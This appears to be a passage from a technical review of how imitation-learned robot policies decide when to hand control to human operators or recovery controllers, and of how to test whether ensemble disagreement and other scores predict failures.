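When the disagreement stays close to the threshold, a simple gate repeatedly hands control over and takes it back, which is called chattering. Chattering interrupts the operator many times, and each intervention may be too short to get the robot out of trouble.

Suppose the disagreement over eight steps is 0.12, 0.22, 0.18, 0.21, 0.19, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.09, regardless of who is in control, and the gate hands off control when disagreement is above 0.20. The next table compares this gate with three modified versions. The last column assumes that each switch, in either direction, takes the operator as much time as ten actions.

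| Rule | Steps under human control | Switches | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 0.20 | 3 | 6 | 63 |
| Return control only below 0.10 | 6 | 2 | 26 |
| Keep human control for at least 5 steps | 5 | 2 | 25 |
| Hand off after 2 high readings in a row | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A separate threshold for returning control and a minimum handoff length each double or nearly double the number of human actions, but cut the total cost by more than half. Requiring two consecutive alarms prevents any handoff here, because the score never stays above the threshold for two steps. That is the right outcome if the high readings were noise, but if the robot was struggling throughout, the rule misses it.

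#### LazyDAgger

LazyDAgger tackles the problem by changing how control returns to the robot. Like SafeDAgger, it calls the human when the predicted difference between the robot's and human's actions exceeds a threshold, $\beta_H$. SafeDAgger also uses this prediction to end the intervention, so one prediction that is too low can return control after a single action. In LazyDAgger, the robot keeps computing its own action while the human steers, and it regains control when the actual difference between the two actions falls below a lower threshold, $\beta_R$. The gap between the thresholds is a hysteresis band, which is standard in control engineering and keeps a thermostat from switching a heater on and off every few seconds.

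Hoque and colleagues tested this by training three simulated robots, with programs as supervisors. Compared with SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger cut switches by 79% on HalfCheetah, 56% on Walker2D and 46% on Ant. Its final performance matched or exceeded that of every other method they tried. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions so that the recordings cover more states. The learned policies were worse without this noise, so the return rule was not the only source of the improvement.

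As with ThriftyDAgger, whether the longer interventions are worthwhile depends on how long a switch takes. On HalfCheetah, LazyDAgger burdened the supervisor less than SafeDAgger at any switch latency. On Ant, it did so only when a switch took longer than 7.6 actions.

They then tried both gates on a real two-armed robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. The policy had finished training, and a person was available to help. The table gives totals over 10 trials for each method.

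| Method | Successes | Switches | Human actions | Robot actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | None | None | 119 |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

SafeDAgger's interventions were often too short to get the cloth through a difficult stage, and five trials ran out of time. The person supplied about half of the actions under LazyDAgger and a quarter under SafeDAgger, which probably explains part of the difference in success.

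The two thresholds were equal in this test, so there was no hysteresis band. The improvement came from comparing the robot's action with the person's actual action instead of a prediction of it. This suggests that the signal used to return control can matter more than the gap between thresholds. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot never handed over control, so no rule for returning control could have prevented them.

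The robot's action can match the human's once by luck, as Menda and colleagues showed for the discrepancy rule. A builder with an ensemble can require both a match and low disagreement among the models before the robot regains control. ThriftyDAgger requires a match and a low estimated risk.

Neither rule works for a fallback controller that only brakes, because braking never matches a policy's command to move. If the scene doesn't change either, the disagreement stays high and the robot waits forever. This fallback needs a time limit after which the robot calls a person.

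### Brief corrections from a recovery controller

Switching is much easier when a program takes over. Chen and colleagues took advantage of this in RESETTLE, which compares two action plans sampled from one frozen policy, whose weights no longer change. They ran the policy on observations from its training recordings, without moving the robot, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the disagreement. For one policy, five recordings gave nearly the same distribution of disagreement as the full training set.

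After two high readings in a row, the recovery controller takes over.

1. It discards the policy's remaining planned actions.
2. It searches successful demonstrations of the same task for the moment whose camera image most resembles the current one.
3. It computes a movement towards the position that the arm had at that moment.
4. A learned network adjusts the movement to the current scene. If the adjustment is too large or points the wrong way, the controller ignores it.
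5. The robot makes one movement, observes the scene again and returns control to the policy. The count of high readings goes back to zero.

The table shows each policy's success rates, in per cent, over 10,030 simulated test cases. The last two columns cover only cases in which the arm started in an unusual position.

| Policy | Alone | With RESETTLE | Alone, unusual start | With RESETTLE, unusual start |
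|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 49.3 | 58.0 | 44.4 | 61.1 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 70.0 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 81.4 |
| QwenPI | 80.2 | 84.6 | 61.0 | 82.4 |

The gains were largest for unusual starting positions, the problem that moving the arm towards a demonstrated position most directly addresses. The corrections changed QwenPI's success rate by at most 1 percentage point in tests with changed instructions, lighting, backgrounds, object layouts or image noise. All these runs used the disagreement trigger, so they don't show how much the same corrections would have helped at randomly chosen moments.

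Chen and colleagues ran 20 trials of each of four tasks on a real arm. Across the three tasks scored as success or failure, QwenPI succeeded in 46 of 60 trials alone and in 53 with RESETTLE. A second policy, VLAct, succeeded in 53 alone and in 57 with RESETTLE. Chance could explain either difference, though both policies improved on every task.

Computing a correction took 83.6 ms, compared with 322 ms to 1.3 seconds for monitoring and planning in a system that relies on a vision-language model. Waiting for two high readings can take longer than computing the correction. QwenPI plans eight actions at a time in these tests, so if the robot executed 20 actions per second, the second high reading would come 0.4 to 0.8 seconds after the trouble began.

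RESETTLE switches often. When QwenPI started from unusual positions, the controller stepped in during 85% of runs, about 30 times on average in each of those. If control went to a person instead, this would be severe chattering. Across all the runs, corrections made up only 2.7% of the actions.

Correcting even one movement can do harm. Under image noise, the policy alone succeeded 86.2% of the time. Success fell to 79.5% with a threshold at the 85th percentile, which triggers corrections more often, and rose to 89.6% with one at the 99th. The lowest threshold worked best for unusual starting positions, and the 95th percentile gave the highest success rate overall.

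The figures for how often the trigger fires are hard to reconcile. Under image noise, it fired in 43% of QwenPI's successful runs and 99% of its failed ones. With RESETTLE active, the controller stepped in during only 8% of the noisy runs. A correction can't affect what happened before it, so the share of runs with at least one trigger should be about the same with or without RESETTLE. Chen and colleagues describe the threshold and the rule as identical in both. The false-alarm rates are therefore less certain than the success rates.

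Some failures set off no alarm because the two sampled plans agreed. For example, the robot put butter next to the basket and picked up the wrong object. In other runs the alarm came too late. In one, a bowl hit a drawer and fell, and the correction began only after the arm had moved on without the bowl.

### One operator, many robots

An operator who serves several robots can help only one at a time, so the response time includes waiting in a queue. Suppose each robot works alone for an average of 10 minutes before it requests help, each intervention takes an average of 1 minute, and both times are exponentially distributed. Standard queueing formulas give these results for one operator.

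| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% of the time | 28 seconds |
| 10 | 79% | 1 minute 44 seconds |
| 15 | 96% | 4 minutes 34 seconds |

Tripling the fleet makes the wait almost ten times as long. Even with five robots, the average wait is far longer than the few seconds that many failures allow, so every robot needs a safe way to wait. False alarms lengthen the queue for the robots that need help.

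*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how to assign human operators when several robots in a fleet need help. The robots share one policy, which trains on everything the operators do. At each step, the program gives every robot a priority score and assigns each free operator to the unassisted robot with the highest score. An operator stays with a robot for a minimum time to prevent rapid switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if an operator is free.

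They compared several ways of scoring which robots should get human help first. One adapts EnsembleDAgger and puts the robots with the highest ensemble variance first, followed by robots that are stuck and need a person to reset them. Their own rule, C.U.R. (constraint, uncertainty, risk), puts stuck robots first because they do nothing until someone comes, then uncertain robots, then robots that a critic rates as likely to get stuck. For a set period at the start, C.U.R. leaves stuck robots idle so that the operators spend their time on steering, which produces training data.

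To judge the rules, Hoque and colleagues measured the return on human effort, which is roughly the fleet's total reward divided by the time people spent helping. In simulation, 100 robots worked with 10 supervisor programs on two walking tasks and one in which a robot hand turned a cube. The robots completed more tasks under C.U.R. than under any other rule, including one that assigned help at random but used about the same amount of human time. The return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high under C.U.R. The robots also needed fewer resets in the walking tasks, but they needed more in the cube task, perhaps because they could rarely succeed alone and each reset gave them another chance to drop the cube.

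The advantage was small when four real robot arms pushed blocks with help from two people over the internet. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty was a weaker signal here because people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. This uncertainty came from the spread of a single network's probabilities over four possible pushes, not from an ensemble.

The study also assumes that operators switch between robots instantly and understand each situation at once. The fleet could perform much worse with real people, especially when interventions are short.

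Helping stuck robots first maximises output when a failure requires little more than a reset, but it can be the wrong order when failures break things. Suppose robot A is stuck and needs 30 seconds of help, while robot B will drop a tray in 40 seconds unless it gets 20 seconds of help. If the operator helps A first, they won't finish helping B until 50 seconds have passed, and the tray will fall. Helping B first saves the tray and makes A wait an extra 20 seconds. A fleet with dangerous or expensive failures should therefore consider how long each robot has before it fails, as well as its uncertainty.

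### Learning when a request is worthwhile

The cut-off in the previous section assumed that the fallback fails at a fixed rate. In practice, this rate depends on the state. Suppose a glass is sliding out of a robot's gripper. The robot has a 95% chance of dropping it alone and a 93% chance with help, because the operator needs several seconds to respond. Another robot faces a blocked doorway and has a 40% chance of failing alone and a 5% chance with help. A gate that calls the operator whenever the chance of failing alone exceeds 50% will call for the glass but not the doorway. A gate that compares the chances of failure with and without help will call for the doorway instead.

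Some systems try to learn this comparison from experience. In *Learning When to Ask for Help* (Igbinedion, 2023), a small network decides at each step whether a navigation robot continues alone or asks for help. The network receives the goal and the image features from the robot's own policy. It trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for using human time. During training, the expert is a program that knows the shortest path.

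The size of the penalty controls how much help the robot uses. In simulated homes, the robot reached its goal in 52% of runs alone. With a high penalty, it asked for help on 13% of the path and succeeded in 62% of runs. With a moderate penalty, it asked for help on 30% of the path and succeeded in 91% of runs, and with no penalty, it asked on 71% of the path and succeeded in 96%. Igbinedion then tested the robot in a simulated university building with a real person as the expert. The robot succeeded in 7% of runs alone and about 93% with help on 23% of the path, but this test had only 14 runs.

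Jiang and colleagues also try to predict whether help will work. They trained their network on 134 recorded simulations of a robot exploring tunnels, in which operators could help by placing waypoints on a map. Besides choosing whether to send an alert, the network learns to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how much it will make after an intervention.

They compared it with a rule that sends an alert if the robot moves less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explores no new ground in 10 seconds. In the study with the Spot robot, each person supervised three 10-minute sessions, one for each row of the table.

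| Alerts | Area explored | Alerts sent | Alerts followed by useful help | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 569 m² | None | Not applicable | 51.5 |
| Threshold rule | 596 m² | 17.0 | 47% | 43.8 |
| Learned rule | 678 m² | 10.7 | 63% | 39.5 |

The robot explored about 14% more ground and sent fewer alerts with the learned rule than with the threshold rule, and people reported less workload. Their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the sessions. The threshold rule waits at least 10 seconds before it sends an alert, and recovery takes another 14 seconds on average, so this kind of rule suits a robot that can safely stand still but not one that is about to fall.

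The network learns only an approximation of an intervention's benefit, because its training reward depends on the progress after a person helps, without subtracting the progress the robot would have made alone. Useful help earns at least 6 points and a step of progress without an alert earns 1, so training can favour asking for help even when the robot is doing well. Two results suggest that this did little damage. The network mostly sent alerts when it predicted that the robot would make little progress alone. When Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without human help, the robot explored 7.7 m² more with help.

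Neither study compares its learned rule with a gate based on disagreement between models, so it is unclear how much switching from such a gate to a learned rule would help. A builder could also combine the two by giving the request network the ensemble's disagreement and the current length of the operator's queue as inputs, then training it on logged handoffs. The logs would have to include some moments when the gate raised an alarm but nobody intervened, because otherwise the network can't learn what the robot would have done alone.

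## Testing whether disagreement predicts failure

A request for help is worthwhile only if the policy would otherwise have failed. The builder can't check this while the gate is in use, because once the operator takes over, nobody finds out what the policy would have done. The builder therefore has to let the policy work alone for a while and compare the logged disagreement with the outcomes.

### Running the policy without handoffs

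1. Train the policy and the ensemble, set the threshold, and then leave them unchanged. The test needs new episodes, because the ensemble members agree unusually well on their own training data and the threshold already fits the episodes that determined it.
2. Run the policy alone in the conditions it will face at work, including awkward ones. The program logs the disagreement at every step, but the gate never hands off control.
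3. Record whether each episode succeeded. For each failure, also record when it happened and the last moment at which the operator or fallback controller could have prevented it.
4. Calculate the detection rate (the share of failed episodes with an alarm), the false-alarm rate (the share of successful episodes with an alarm) and the lead time of each correct alarm.

When a failure could injure someone or break equipment, the builder has to test in a simulator or with soft objects. If a person stops the robot to prevent damage, nobody knows whether that episode would have failed, so it should be counted separately.

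The detection rate should include only alarms that leave enough time to act. Suppose a gate raises an alarm in all five failed episodes. Four of the alarms come 6, 4, 2 and 1 seconds before the failure, and the fifth comes 1 second after it. The detection rate is 100% if any alarm counts, but an operator who needs 3 seconds to act could have helped in only two of the five episodes.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold, from high to low. In an invented example, the peak disagreement was 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 in four failed episodes, and 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1 in five successful ones.

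| Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.55 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.45 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.25 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.12 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 |

For episodes, the area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode has a higher peak than a randomly chosen successful one. Here the failed episode has the higher peak in 16 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.80. An uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5.

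The AUC averages over every threshold, including ones that no builder would choose. If an operator can tolerate false alarms in only 5% of successful episodes, the detection rate at that false-alarm rate matters more than the AUC.

#### Long episodes look uncertain

Failed episodes often last longer than successful ones, because the robot gets stuck and keeps trying until time runs out. A longer episode has more chances to produce a high disagreement reading, so an episode's highest reading can appear to predict failure even when the readings are pure noise. If successful episodes last 100 steps, failed ones last 250, and the readings are random, then the highest of the 350 readings in a pair of one successful and one failed episode is equally likely to fall on any step. It falls in the failed episode with probability 250/350, which gives an AUC of about 0.71.

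The builder can avoid this by comparing episodes over the same number of steps. In the example, using only the first 100 steps of every episode brings the AUC back to 0.5.

### When failures are rare

Suppose a policy fails in 50 of 1,000 episodes, and the gate detects 80% of failures but also raises false alarms in 10% of successful episodes. It then raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms are correct.

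The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how often the policy fails. In the next table, the gate stays the same and only the policy changes.

| Failures in 1,000 episodes | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 5 | 4 | 99.5 | 4% |

As the policy improves, a larger share of the same gate's alarms are false. If the policy fails in 5% of episodes, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4.2% for half the alarms to be right. An alarm that is right 30% of the time can still be worth answering if a failure is far worse than a handoff.

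Test sets usually contain a much higher share of failures than real use does. In the surgical tests by Huang and colleagues, four runs failed for every one that succeeded, and 98% of the ensemble's alarms were correct. If the policy failed only 5% of the time and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 40% of the alarms would be correct.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure when failures are rare. The gate in the first example classifies 895 of the 1,000 episodes correctly, but a gate that never raises an alarm classifies 950 correctly. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful episodes without an alarm, is 0.85 for the first gate and 0.50 for the second. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* also uses a weighted accuracy, which multiplies the detection rate by the share of successes and the no-alarm rate by the share of failures,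 then adds the two. The first gate's weighted accuracy is 0.805, so accuracy figures from different papers may not be comparable.

Rare failures also take a lot of time to collect. It took 1,000 episodes to get 50 failures, and with 40 of them detected, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. The same study used 2,000 runs for its simulated tasks but only 50 for its robot tasks because real runs take so much of people's time.

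### Why success with help proves little

Many papers report how often the robot succeeds when it can call an operator. This success rate depends on both the gate's timing and the operator's skill. In the next example, a policy fails in 50 of 100 episodes, and the operator rescues every episode in which the gate hands over control.

| Rule for handing off | Episodes with a handoff | Successes |
|---|---|---|
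| Never | 0 | 50 |
| 60 episodes chosen at random | 60 | 80 |
| Weak gate (32 failures detected, 28 false alarms) | 60 | 82 |
| Good gate (45 failures detected, 15 false alarms) | 60 | 95 |

The weak gate raises success from 50% to 82%, but random handoffs at the same rate would have raised it to 80%. Without that comparison, the gate would seem to contribute much more than it does. Success rates with help also tend to be close to 100%, which makes gates hard to tell apart. In the ThriftyDAgger comparison, for example, at least 18 of 20 trials succeeded with either gate.

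Random handoffs should take as much of the operator's time as the gate's handoffs do, and come at similar points in the task. One way to do this is to record when the gate hands off in each episode, then replay those times in a different episode. The operator does about as much work, but the handoffs no longer depend on the robot's current situation.

The builder should also compare the disagreement gate with a simple time limit. If successful episodes finish within 100 steps and failed ones stall until step 250, a rule that calls the operator at step 120 catches every stall without false alarms and needs no ensemble. Jones and colleagues' chemistry robot often failed at lifting by running out of time, so a time limit might have caught many of those failures. It would miss early failures, such as a vial dropped in the first second.

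### What ensembles detected on surgical tasks

Huang and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown of what an ensemble detects, separating 20 kinds of failure. Of the 320 failures, 90 happened naturally, and the researchers induced the other 230 in ways such as opening the gripper, moving the tissue or freezing the camera image.

The table groups the failures into four categories and compares the ensemble of three policies with two other detectors. The familiarity score is logpZO, from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*. It trains a network to turn observations from successful demonstrations into noise with a bell-shaped distribution, so an unfamiliar observation comes out far from the centre. The motion model is Huang and colleagues' own detector, which predicts how the camera view should change. Both use the wrist camera, and logpZO also uses the arm's position readings.

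| Kind of failure | Ensemble | Familiarity score | Motion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp missed, insecure or lost | 68 of 90 (76%) | 53 of 90 (59%) | 87 of 90 (97%) |
| Object or tool in the wrong place | 3 of 50 (6%) | 43 of 50 (86%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Disturbance in the scene | 25 of 80 (31%) | 45 of 80 (56%) | 79 of 80 (99%) |
| Faulty sensing or movement | 7 of 100 (7%) | 57 of 100 (57%) | 99 of 100 (99%) |
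| False alarms in successful runs | 2 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The ensemble was better than the familiarity score at detecting grasp failures and much worse at everything else. One possible reason is that a robot that has lost its object can do several things next, so the policies choose different actions. When simulated blood covered the camera images, the ensemble detected 3 of 40 failures and the familiarity score detected all 40. The main policy relies on a pretrained image network with fixed weights. If all three ensemble members use it, they may make the same errors on a blurred image.

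These results are averages over very different tasks. On the real robot, the ensemble detected 26 of 40 failures when the robot pulled back tissue but only 6 of 40 when it inserted a shunt, a small tube.

The experiment tests detection more than prediction. Three people marked when each failure began, except for induced failures in simulation, which kept their original labels. A failure counted as detected only if the score was above the threshold at that moment or later, so a warning that ended before then did not count. An induced failure may also have no earlier warning signs, since a policy cannot foresee that a researcher is about to open the gripper.

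The delays suggest that such alarms are more useful for recovery than for prevention. On average, the motion model raised its alarm 0.98 seconds after the failure began. On failures that both detectors caught, the ensemble was about 1.4 seconds slower than the motion model. Alarms this late cannot stop a needle from falling but may come soon enough for the robot to pick it up again.

Inducing failures can also make a detector look better than it is. The motion model detected 98.7% of the induced failures and 87.8% of the natural ones. Some faults may not need a learned detector, and Huang and colleagues point out that a dedicated check could catch a frozen camera.

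### What ensembles detected on ordinary manipulation tasks

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, ran a test close to the one described above. They trained policies to succeed about half the time, ran each for 100 simulated episodes without help, and recorded whether the gate would have asked for help. One of the gates they compared was an EnsembleDAgger gate with five diffusion policies.

The Diff-DAgger gate needs only one policy. During training, a diffusion policy receives a recorded action with noise added and learns to remove the noise. The gate adds noise to the action the policy has just proposed and measures the policy's error in removing it. If the policy has learned to turn both left and right in a situation, it should remove the noise well for either turn, so the error stays low even where an ensemble would disagree. The gate triggers a request for help when this error exceeds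 a percentile of its values on the training data, usually the 99th, for one step or two consecutive steps.

The next table shows ensemble results from both studies. The first four tasks come from Huang and colleagues, and the rest come from Diff-DAgger. Random alarms would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

| Task | Robot | Failures detected | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
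| Picking up a needle | Simulated | 34% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Placing a ring over a post | Simulated | 25% | 5% | 0.60 |
| Pulling back tissue | Real | 65% | 5% | 0.80 |
| Inserting a shunt | Real | 15% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Stacking cubes | Simulated | 81% | 69% | 0.56 |
| Pushing a block, one expert | Simulated | 100% | 89% | 0.56 |
| Pushing a block, two experts | Simulated | 29% | 10% | 0.60 |
| Plugging in a charger | Simulated | 22% | 73% | 0.25 |

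Except on the tissue task, the ensembles did only modestly better than random alarms, or did worse than them. On the four Diff-DAgger tasks, the single-policy gate scored between 0.75 and 0.88. ThriftyDAgger's gate, which adds an estimate of risk, did about as badly as the ensemble.

The plugging result is not reliable. The ensemble's reported accuracy on that task is 0.37, but accuracy has to lie between the detection rate (0.22) and the share of successful episodes without an alarm (0.27), so at least one of the three figures is wrong.

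The two studies set thresholds differently, which explains part of the pattern. Huang and colleagues limited false alarms per episode. Lee and colleagues used a percentile of per-step scores from the training data, where ensemble members agree most closely, so ordinary new states can exceed the threshold often enough to interrupt most episodes. But the threshold rule can't account for the whole gap, because the single-policy gate used the same percentiles and raised false alarms in only 23% of successful stacking episodes.

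The pushing task shows that the demonstrations can make a threshold less effective. When trained on one expert's demonstrations, the ensemble flagged nearly every episode. When trained on demonstrations from two experts, one turning the block clockwise and the other counterclockwise, it detected only 29% of failures, even though Lee and colleagues had lowered the percentile used to set the threshold from the 99th to the 90th. They suggest that the conflicting demonstrations increased disagreement on the training data, which raised the threshold so much that disagreement during failures often did not exceed it.

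Lee and colleagues also compared the policies that each method produced from the same number of expert demonstrations. On seven of eight simulated versions of the tasks, EnsembleDAgger's policy succeeded less often than one cloned from ordinary demonstrations. On plugging with camera images, EnsembleDAgger's policy succeeded 37% of the time, the cloned policy 49%, and Diff-DAgger's 84%. They attribute EnsembleDAgger's poor results to the missed failures, which can leave the robot far from the states that matter for the task. They did not run the ensemble on their two real-robot tasks.

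The tests on large pretrained policies by Römer and Keller and their colleagues gave similarly mixed results.

### A benchmark without ensembles

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* compares nine scores on four simulated and two real tasks. It leaves out ensembles on the grounds that they take too much computation and that earlier work had found random network distillation does better. This method trains one network, on data from successful runs only, to copy the outputs of another with fixed random weights. The copy is poor on unfamiliar inputs, so its error serves as the score. Huang and colleagues' results fit the decision to leave out ensembles, since their version of the method detected 42.2% of failures from the wrist camera, against 32.2% for the ensemble at the same false-alarm rate.

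The study's results set a standard for ensembles to meet. Choosing the best score for each test gave an average balanced accuracy of about 0.76 in simulation and 0.74 on the robot. A builder can't count on reaching these figures, because that choice requires knowing the results.

The study also measures how quickly each alarm is raised, but from the start of the episode rather than relative to the failure. An alarm at 5 seconds gets the same figure whether the robot drops its object at 6 seconds or at 3. The study does compare alarm times with the average length of a successful run. By that standard, STAC, which compares overlapping plans from 256 sampled actions, was too slow to be practical, because it usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have ended.

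On the real robot, thresholds set on successful runs under ordinary conditions often failed when the conditions changed. One test started with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. With those thresholds, several scores flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Thresholds set on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but this requires collecting new runs for every change.

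Whether those alarms were false depends on what counts as a failure. Many of the successful runs were slow or jerky, and the study suggests that perhaps they should count as failures too. The builder should decide how to classify such runs before looking at the scores. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) addresses the opposite case, harmless anomalies. A detector first flags anything unlike the demonstrations, and a vision-language model then discards the anomalies that don't threaten the task.

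### How much help a gate uses

Some studies evaluate a gate by how much human control it uses. Yuan and colleagues compared EnsembleDAgger, human-gated control and their own system, uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS). UPS samples ten plans from one policy, predicts the result of each with a learned world model, and has a vision-language model choose the result that fits the instruction. The robot asks the person a question if several results seem to fit, and asks the person to take control if none does.

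The intervention rate is the number of steps under human control divided by the length of the run, averaged over runs.

| Task | Robot | EnsembleDAgger | Human decides | UPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup in a bin | Real | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Inserting a block in a hole | Real | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Placing a nut on a peg | Simulated | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.058 |

On the block task, the ensemble used more than four times as much human control as a person watching the robot thought necessary. These tasks are hard for a gate based on action variance because each could end in two acceptable ways and the demonstrations included both. For example, the cup could go in either bin, and the nut's handle could face left or right.

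The way human control is counted favours UPS. A question without a takeover counts as one step of human control, so in a run of 300 steps it adds about 0.003 to the rate. If reading and answering the question takes as long as 30 steps, it should add 0.10, which is more than UPS's reported rate on any task. UPS is also the only one of the three methods that can ask questions, and half the test instructions were ambiguous, such as telling the robot to put the cup "in a bin" when there were two.

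The ensemble's rate also depends on its threshold. A high enough threshold would cut the rate from 0.26 to 0.06, or to zero, but the ensemble would miss more failures. A fair comparison would set every automatic gate to the same rate of human control and then count the failures each one missed. Yuan and colleagues report how often UPS asked for unnecessary help, but for EnsembleDAgger they give only the intervention rate and the success of the retrained policy.

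That success rate is weak evidence about the gate. On the cup task, the original policy succeeded in 14 of 40 trials. After retraining on the same number of interventions, it succeeded in 18 with EnsembleDAgger and 21 with human-gated control, a difference that chance could easily explain. UPS succeeded in 34, but it also chose among ten plans and asked questions during the test, so its lead doesn't come from better-timed interventions alone.

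### Does a better score change the decisions?

Gaus and colleagues asked whether ensembles lead to better decisions than scores that take less computation. Their models classify the activity in recordings of people, and a gate determines whether to accept the answer. On the Ego4D dataset, which has seven activities, the classifier was right 63.5% of the time.

The study used rank correlation to measure how well each score ranked errors above correct answers. Softmax entropy, which measures how evenly a single network spreads its probability over the possible answers, had a correlation of 0.288 and an AUC of 0.666. An ensemble of three networks had a correlation of 0.300 and an AUC of 0.673. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes 30 passes, had a correlation of 0.264 with one formula and 0.283 with another.

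When the gates let the robot act in the same share of cases, the ensemble and the single network made the same decision 99.5% of the time, even though the ensemble needs three times the computation. Two unrelated gates that each let the robot act in 80% of cases would agree only 68% of the time.

The result has limited bearing on the gates in earlier sections because the ensemble's score was the entropy of its predictions, not the disagreement between its members. That entropy also includes ordinary ambiguity between activities. Many robot policies also have no equivalent of softmax entropy to use instead.

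#### The threshold and the collisions

The choice of threshold mattered much more. If the system acted only on its most confident 10% of answers, its error rate fell from 36.5% to 19.9%, but the person would have had to handle the other 90% of cases. Random handoffs would have left the error rate at 36.5%, so the score was informative.

To study the consequences, Gaus and colleagues built a simple navigation simulation in which a robot has to pass through a narrow gap by going left, straight or right. The program numbers the seven activities and assigns each to one of the three moves by its remainder after division by 3. If the classifier's answer leads to the wrong move, the robot may collide. If the gate hands off control, the robot follows a cautious fallback and incurs a fixed penalty.

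As the gate let the robot act more often, the collision rate rose from 0.072 to 0.352 and the average cost from 1.52 to 3.73. A random gate would also cause more collisions as it let the robot act more often, so this range shows the effect of the threshold, not the quality of the score. With the robot acting in 40% of cases, four scores led to nearly the same collision rate. The ensemble was not one of the four, so its effect on collisions remains untested. The activity labels have no natural connection to the three moves, and the experiment did not involve controlling a real robot.

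A score can also rank errors well but give inaccurate probabilities, which is a problem if the gate weighs the chance of failure against the consequences of each choice. Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked one vision-language model five times what the person in a video would do next and combined the answers in several ways. The method that ranked best, measured by the model's accuracy when the gate let through fewer answers, gave the least accurate probabilities for its top answer.

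#### Weak models and new activities

A score can rank errors only if the model is accurate enough. Gaus and colleagues trained the same classifier on between 5% and 70% of the data, with three random starts for each amount. Below a certain accuracy, the ranking was weak and varied between starts. This cut-off was about 33% on a dataset with 20 activities, 58% on Ego4D, and 70% on a daily-living dataset with eight activities. A builder therefore can't reuse a cut-off from another task, and should repeat the test after any large change to the policy.

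They also removed half the frames from the recordings. On Ego4D, with a threshold that had let the system act in 80% of ordinary cases, the error rate when it acted fell from 38.8% to 11.5%. Even a perfect ranking would have to hand off at least 31% of cases to reach 11.5%. The gate probably handed off far more, because the most confident 10% of ordinary answers still had an error rate of 19.9%. Error rates should therefore be reported with the share of cases in which the robot acted.

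The gate failed when the activity was new. Gaus and colleagues left a fifth of the activities out of training and checked whether softmax entropy was higher on those activities. The AUC was 0.35 on Ego4D, 0.49 on the daily-living data and 0.42 on the third dataset, all below the 0.5 expected by chance. On Ego4D, the classifier gave its top answer an average probability of 0.738 for new activities and 0.663 for familiar ones, probably because the new activities resembled activities in the training data. When the rarest activities were left out instead, the AUC on Ego4D rose to 0.67. A gate can therefore pass a test that includes only obviously strange inputs and still be most likely to leave the policy in control when an input is subtly new.
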